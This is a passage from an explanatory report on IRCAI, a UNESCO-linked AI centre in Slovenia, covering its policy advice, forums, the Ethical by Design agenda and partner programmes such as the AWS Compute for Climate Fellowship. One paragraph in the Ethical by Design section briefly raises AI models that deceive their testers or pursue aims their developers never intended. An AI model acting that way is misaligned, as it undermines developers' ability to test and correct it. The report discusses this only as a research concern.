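The centre's experts helped to prepare a profile of digital innovation in Georgia, with a focus on AI, which the International Telecommunication Union published around the start of 2024. This is the clearest example of the centre advising on a single country's situation, but the centre does not name a Georgian law or strategy that followed.

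In late 2026 IRCAI also listed *Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of Older Persons* among its latest reports. The subject fits with Slovenia's push at the UN for a treaty on older people's rights. No law, strategy or UNESCO document appears to cite the report.

The centre also advises governments through teaching and visits. In 2026 it supported a school on digital policy for Caribbean leaders in Kingston, Jamaica. In May it received experts from the Eastern Partnership, the EU's programme with six neighbouring countries, including Georgia. Such contacts may influence officials without being cited, so they are hard to assess from outside.

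### Forums and diplomatic events

Much of the centre's policy work consists of events, where its role ranges from organiser to guest. UNESCO holds its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in a different country each time, and Slovenia hosted the second in February 2024. GOV.SI's *Humanity 5.0 without neglect is our biggest and most difficult challenge* (2024) describes a panel on women and AI that was probably part of that forum. Two of the panel's ten speakers were from UNESCO, and GOV.SI lists none of the ten as affiliated with the centre. After the 2025 forum, the centre publicised the prizes for the best papers and UNESCO's volume of proceedings.

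More than 60 ministers and other international representatives attended the 2026 forum in Riyadh in September. The Saudi centre ICAIRE, whose name is easy to confuse with IRCAI's, issued a joint statement there with UNESCO and the Saudi government, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). IRCAI had no visible part in the statement.

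IRCAI attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 as a guest and organised a workshop there. The workshop was on AI ethics and education for democracy, according to IRCAI's *AI Action Summit 2025 Recap* (2025). Shawe-Taylor co-led the workshop, and an EU research project supported it.

The centre has had a larger role in events with Slovenian diplomats. In 2021, when Slovenia held the presidency of the EU Council, the centre ran a series of AI events with Slovenian embassies and missions. IRCAI's *World Series events on AI* counts 13 events in 12 countries, in cities from Ottawa to Tokyo. Subjects included the future of work, the data economy and environmental protection.

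Slovenia's mission to the UN then helped the centre present its project lists in New York and online. The agenda for a May 2023 session listed speeches by a Slovenian minister, a UNESCO assistant director-general and the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council, followed by three-minute slots for 13 teams from the Global Top 100. The session was also billed as the launch of the call for a 2023 list, but no 2023 list appeared.

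These events gave Slovenia, a country of two million people, something to offer in international debates on AI. But a place on an agenda is weak evidence of influence on policy, and the centre names no government decision that resulted from the series.

### The Ethical by Design agenda

In early autumn 2026, IRCAI announced an international "Research Agenda for Ethical by Design Artificial Intelligence". It presented the agenda as a response to the global debate on AI safety, at a time when "leading technology executives" were making calls of their own. Little information about the agenda is available beyond the centre's news page. Its text and authors are hard to find, and it is unclear which executives the centre meant.

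The idea in the title, ethics by design, grew out of European research in the 2010s, possibly as an extension of privacy by design, which means building data protection into a system from the start. In 2019 the European Parliament called for every AI model in use to have "ethics by design", before researchers had worked out in any detail how developers should do this.

In its early years, the centre committed on its AI and ethics page to being "ethical by design" in its own work, and proposed a working group to help define the term. The group would also oversee the ethics of all the centre's projects, partnerships and funding bids, partly to avoid "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics as a cover. The centre does not appear to have published any of the group's decisions.

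UNESCO favours the same approach. Tawfik Jelassi, the UNESCO assistant director-general who spoke at several of the centre's UN events, defended it at a panel in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* (2026), he argued that people trust ethical systems more and adopt them more widely, and that developers should build ethics in instead of correcting systems afterwards.

For an ordinary computer program this is good advice, because changes usually cost less before release. With language models, design and correction are harder to separate. Llama 2 picked up insults to gay people from its training text, without anyone at Meta deciding that it should use them. A developer can filter that text, train the model further on people's judgements and test it before release, but the further training corrects a model that has already learned the stereotypes.

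The debate on AI safety raises a more serious difficulty, because much of it concerns models that deceive their testers or pursue aims their developers never intended. Good principles at the design stage do not rule this out, since training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. An agenda that addresses these concerns would have to include research on this problem, such as better ways to check what a model has learned. An agenda that deals mainly with principles and consultation will help more with problems like gender bias, where developers broadly know which behaviour to look for.

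The agenda was only a few months old at the end of 2026, and no law, strategy or UNESCO document appears to have used it yet.

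## Programmes with companies, research networks and schools

The centre's partner programmes are easier to document than its policy work because they have budgets, entrants and winners. But nearly all the information comes from the partners, whose announcements are good evidence of how much they offered and who took part, but much weaker evidence of any effect on the SDGs. No independent evaluation of any of these programmes appears to be public.

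### The Compute for Climate Fellowship

In 2023 the centre and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, founded the Compute for Climate Fellowship for start-ups working on climate and energy technology. Each start-up spends about three months building a proof of concept, an early version that shows whether an idea can work. AWS pays for the computing with credits that are valid only for its own services, so start-ups can use them to train an AI model or simulate a reactor, but not to pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment.

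| Cohort | Winners announced | Start-ups | AWS credits | Average per start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | March 2024 | 4 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| 2024 | November 2024 | 8 | up to $1.5 million | up to $188,000 |
| 2025 | July 2025 | 23 | up to $4 million | up to $174,000 |
| 2026 | November 2026 | 10 | up to $2 million | up to $200,000 |

AWS's *Funding the future* gives the amount for the first cohort, *Announcement* (Kaufman, 2025) gives the next two, and *AWS opens applications for the Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026* (Lucke, Ismail and de Chateauvieux, 2026) gives the last. All but the first are upper limits, and AWS has not said how much the start-ups used. Lucke and colleagues do not explain why the offer halved in 2026.

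The companies in the 2025 cohort work in a wide range of fields. Rainstick, an Indigenous-led Australian company, develops electrical treatments that help seeds grow. CounterCurrent, also Australian, uses ocean forecasts to plan shipping routes that save fuel. Xcimer Energy simulates lasers for fusion power.

Private companies from any country could apply for the 2026 Compute for Climate Fellowship if they were no more than ten years old and had a technical team able to build the project. According to IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship 2026* (2026), a proposal had to show potential for significant global impact and explain why it needed advanced computing. Applicants also had to show responsible practices, such as testing their models for bias. After interviews with the finalists, IRCAI (2026) announced the ten winners on 30 November.

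It is not clear who makes the final choice of winners. Three of the five chairs for 2026 work for AWS. The other two are Orlic, from the centre, and Aidan O'Sullivan of University College London, who also chairs the centre's scientific committee on AI and climate change. When the partners announced the first winners, Orlic said "we diligently worked to select the very best", so the centre evidently takes part in the choice. It also provides scientific mentors, who only advise. The start-ups build the projects themselves and keep the intellectual property.

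### What AWS gains

AWS gains potential customers. A start-up that builds its software on AWS has a reason to stay after the credits run out, because moving to another provider takes work. Rejected applicants who qualify can get $5,000 in credits, so the programme brings in users well beyond the winners. The credits probably also cost AWS less than their face value, since they pay for its own services at list price.

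The rule that projects must need advanced computing also suits AWS. It makes sense for a computing grant, but it excludes climate projects whose main obstacle is something else, such as planning permission or the price of steel. One of the seven subject areas for 2026 includes the cooling and energy use of data centres, which are among AWS's largest concerns.

AWS also gets publicity with a UN connection. It sponsored *8 startups join elite climate tech fellowship*, an Axios article about the second cohort, and the partners offer to present results at UN events. The announcements describe the centre as being under the auspices of UNESCO, which gives a corporate start-up programme a public character that AWS could not easily provide alone. In return, the centre gets a programme with millions of dollars in computing that it could hardly have funded itself.

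### Realta Fusion, from proposal to published papers

Realta Fusion, an American company in the first cohort, is the best-documented case. It aims to generate power by fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. This requires a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Realta's design, a magnetic mirror, holds the plasma in a tube whose magnetic field is stronger at both ends, so most particles bounce back instead of escaping.

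Particles that travel too directly along the tube still escape. The gap they leave in the range of particle motions can set off waves in the plasma, which cause more particles to escape. Realta proposed to simulate the plasma's stability using cloud computing, according to Amazon's *Compute for Climate Fellowship announces inaugural winners and opens applications for 2024* (2024). Such simulations usually require a supercomputer.

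*Drift-cyclotron loss-cone instability in 3D simulations of a sloshing-ion simple mirror* (Tran, Frank and colleagues, 2024) models these waves in an experimental mirror in Wisconsin. In the simulations, the waves grew within 10 millionths of a second and made the plasma leak faster. Adding cooler particles made the simulated mirror hold its hot ones two to five times better, which broadly agrees with measurements from older mirrors. The paper's acknowledgements list the fellowship as one of several sources of computing.

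Sam Frank, who leads Realta's computational physics team, wrote a companion paper, *Confinement performance predictions for a high field axisymmetric tandem mirror* (2024), which describes software that links several physics programs. One calculates the magnetic field and another calculates how the particles move and collide. The particles' behaviour changes the field, so the software repeats the calculation with the updated values. A company press release, reposted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison as *Realta fusion models commercially viable energy gain in magnetic mirror power plant*, gives the main prediction that a machine with a 50-metre central section could produce over five times as much power as it takes to heat the plasma.

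The fellowship therefore contributed to research published in the *Journal of Plasma Physics*, though the size of its contribution is uncertain. Realta also had private investors and support from the US Department of Energy, so it might have run the simulations without the fellowship, perhaps later. The prediction concerns a power plant that has not been built, and any cut in emissions is even further off.

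The proposal also included a promise to help "democratize access for the whole fusion industry". The main simulation program in the paper by Tran and colleagues is publicly available, but it comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Realta's own software is trademarked as RealTwin, and the press release does not mention sharing it. The release also does not mention the centre and credits only AWS with selecting the company.

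The evidence for other winners is thinner. IRCAI's *Compute for Climate Fellowship* quotes the head of Aigen, which makes solar-powered weeding robots, as saying that the programme cut the time needed to develop its AI models from weeks to days. It also credits Smartex, whose cameras find faults in fabric during knitting, with preventing more than a million kilograms of textile waste in three years. That figure covers the company's product as a whole, and Smartex joined the fellowship only in late 2024, so much of the saving probably came earlier.

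### The AI for Equity Challenge

The centre and AWS also worked with Zindi, the data science platform on the 2025 project list, on the AI for Equity Challenge. In the first round of this contest about climate, health and gender, organisations proposed problems for AI developers to solve. An expert committee judged the proposals on points such as feasibility, likely impact and data quality, and chose one from the Kuyesera AI Lab in Malawi and one from Sokoine University of Agriculture in Tanzania.

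Developers then had two months to build models on Zindi. IRCAI (2025) reports 1,300 entrants from 90 countries and 63,000 hours of work, or about 48 hours per entrant. Zindi's *AWS AI for Equity Challenge* lists the prizes, AI solutions and support as worth a total of $275,000.

The Malawian task was to find damaged buildings and other infrastructure in aerial photographs, so that aid could reach communities after a disaster. Mark Landry, from the United States, won with large AI models that can interpret images. The Tanzanian task was to predict outbreaks of waterborne disease, which disproportionately affect women and children. Yisak Berhanu, from Ethiopia, won with LightGBM, a free tool that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He led mainly because of how he combined the data. Models of this kind run on ordinary computers, so a health office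 could afford to use one.

The two organisations that set the tasks own the winning solutions, according to IRCAI's *AI for Equity Challenge*. This is sensible because they know the local problem and have a reason to use the result. Berhanu also offered to help health organisations deploy his model. But such contests normally rank models by how well they predict data the organisers held back. Besides an accurate model, a health office needs fresh data every week and staff who can act on a warning. Neither organisation appears to have reported using its model in a real disaster or outbreak.

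### NAIXUS, the research network

The centre launched NAIXUS in 2022 to connect institutions that work on AI and the SDGs. IRCAI counted more than 30 initial partners, while its *NAIXUS NETWORK* lists 27, including the centre itself. The listed members include the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, UNICEF's headquarters and the University of Gothenburg. Some have close ties to the centre's leadership. Shawe-Taylor has long worked for University College London and is a trustee of the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, both of which are members.

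Seven of the 27 NAIXUS members are African, including the University of Pretoria, the University of Cape Coast and Masakhane, a foundation for research on African languages. This fits the 2020 agreement's special emphasis on Africa. Membership is free and open to institutions that do research, but not to individuals. The network's plans included shared research agendas, staff exchanges and doctoral programmes with companies, but it does not appear to have published a budget for them.

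African members met in Accra, Ghana, in September 2023 during the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers. They also held a workshop there on data sharing, ethics and cooperation between disciplines, described in IRCAI's *Workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba 2023* (2023). At their meeting, the members set up a group to draft ethical guidelines and agreed to write policy briefs and organise webinars, according to IRCAI's *In Person Meeting of the African Members of the NAIXUS Network* (2023). The account mentions research projects and "success stories" but does not name any. Neither the guidelines nor the briefs appear to have been published.

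NAIXUS produced a journal and helped to judge the AI for Equity Challenge. At a training school in Trieste in March 2025, the centre still presented the network as a current activity. But NAIXUS does not appear in any of the 2026 headlines on the centre's news page, and its last visible joint work was the judging, which ended in June 2025. Members may still cooperate informally, but NAIXUS looks dormant as an organised network.

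### RAIDO and other EU research

In autumn 2023 the centre announced that it had secured "9 million" in EU funding for RAIDO (Reliable AI and Data Optimisation), a project that aims to develop a framework for trustworthy AI that uses less energy. RAIDO is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and IRCAI describes itself as the project's primary coordinator.

The 9 million, presumably in euros, is almost certainly the grant for the whole consortium, although the headline gives the impression that the centre received it all. Horizon Europe projects of this type normally require at least three independent organisations from different countries, and the partners divide the grant. The centre has not said how large its share is, so the figure is a poor guide to its income.

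RAIDO is one of 18 projects listed on IRCAI's research page. Others deal with rare diseases, cybersecurity and AI in public administration. At least one is older than the centre. TheyBuyForYou, a project on public procurement data listed as TBFY, began in 2018.

The centre's research produced the SDG Observatory, a website that brings together statistics, scientific papers, policies and news in more than 60 languages. A water official could use it to compare water stress between countries and look for reports of floods. The centre's slides from Trieste, IRCAI's *AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), list the Microsoft Academic Graph as a source of papers. Microsoft retired that database at the end of 2021, so the science section may be out of date unless the centre has found a replacement. The slides show what users can do with the site but not how many people use it.

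The national research register, COBISS, lists five researchers in the centre's group, far fewer than its team page does. It links the group to 64 publications in Scopus, a large database of research papers, with about 2,800 citations. This is a respectable record for five people, though the register counts publications by person, so the total can include papers that Shawe-Taylor and others wrote in other jobs.

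### The journal, the olympiad and AI4SDG

*The Journal of Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development* is the most durable result of NAIXUS. According to the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, the partners launched it at the institute's 20th anniversary in March 2024. The first issue followed that autumn. The journal has since called for papers on AI in courts, education and the media, and in 2026 it published a special issue on AI and democracy. It is still too new for citations to be a good measure of its influence.

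The centre helped to organise the first International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad for school pupils in September 2024, with 90 participants. It hosted the second in Ljubljana in February 2026 and announced 102 participants. The contest is separate from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which began in Bulgaria in August 2024. In November 2023, the centre hosted a four-day conference on AI in education for teachers from Europe and Asia, with support from Slovenia's foreign ministry. It does not seem to have published any follow-up on whether the pupils went on to study AI or the teachers changed their lessons.

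The newest of these activities is AI4SDG, a workshop on using AI to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. IRCAI published an account of it on 16 October 2026. Seven weeks later, no joint project or publication from the workshop was visible.
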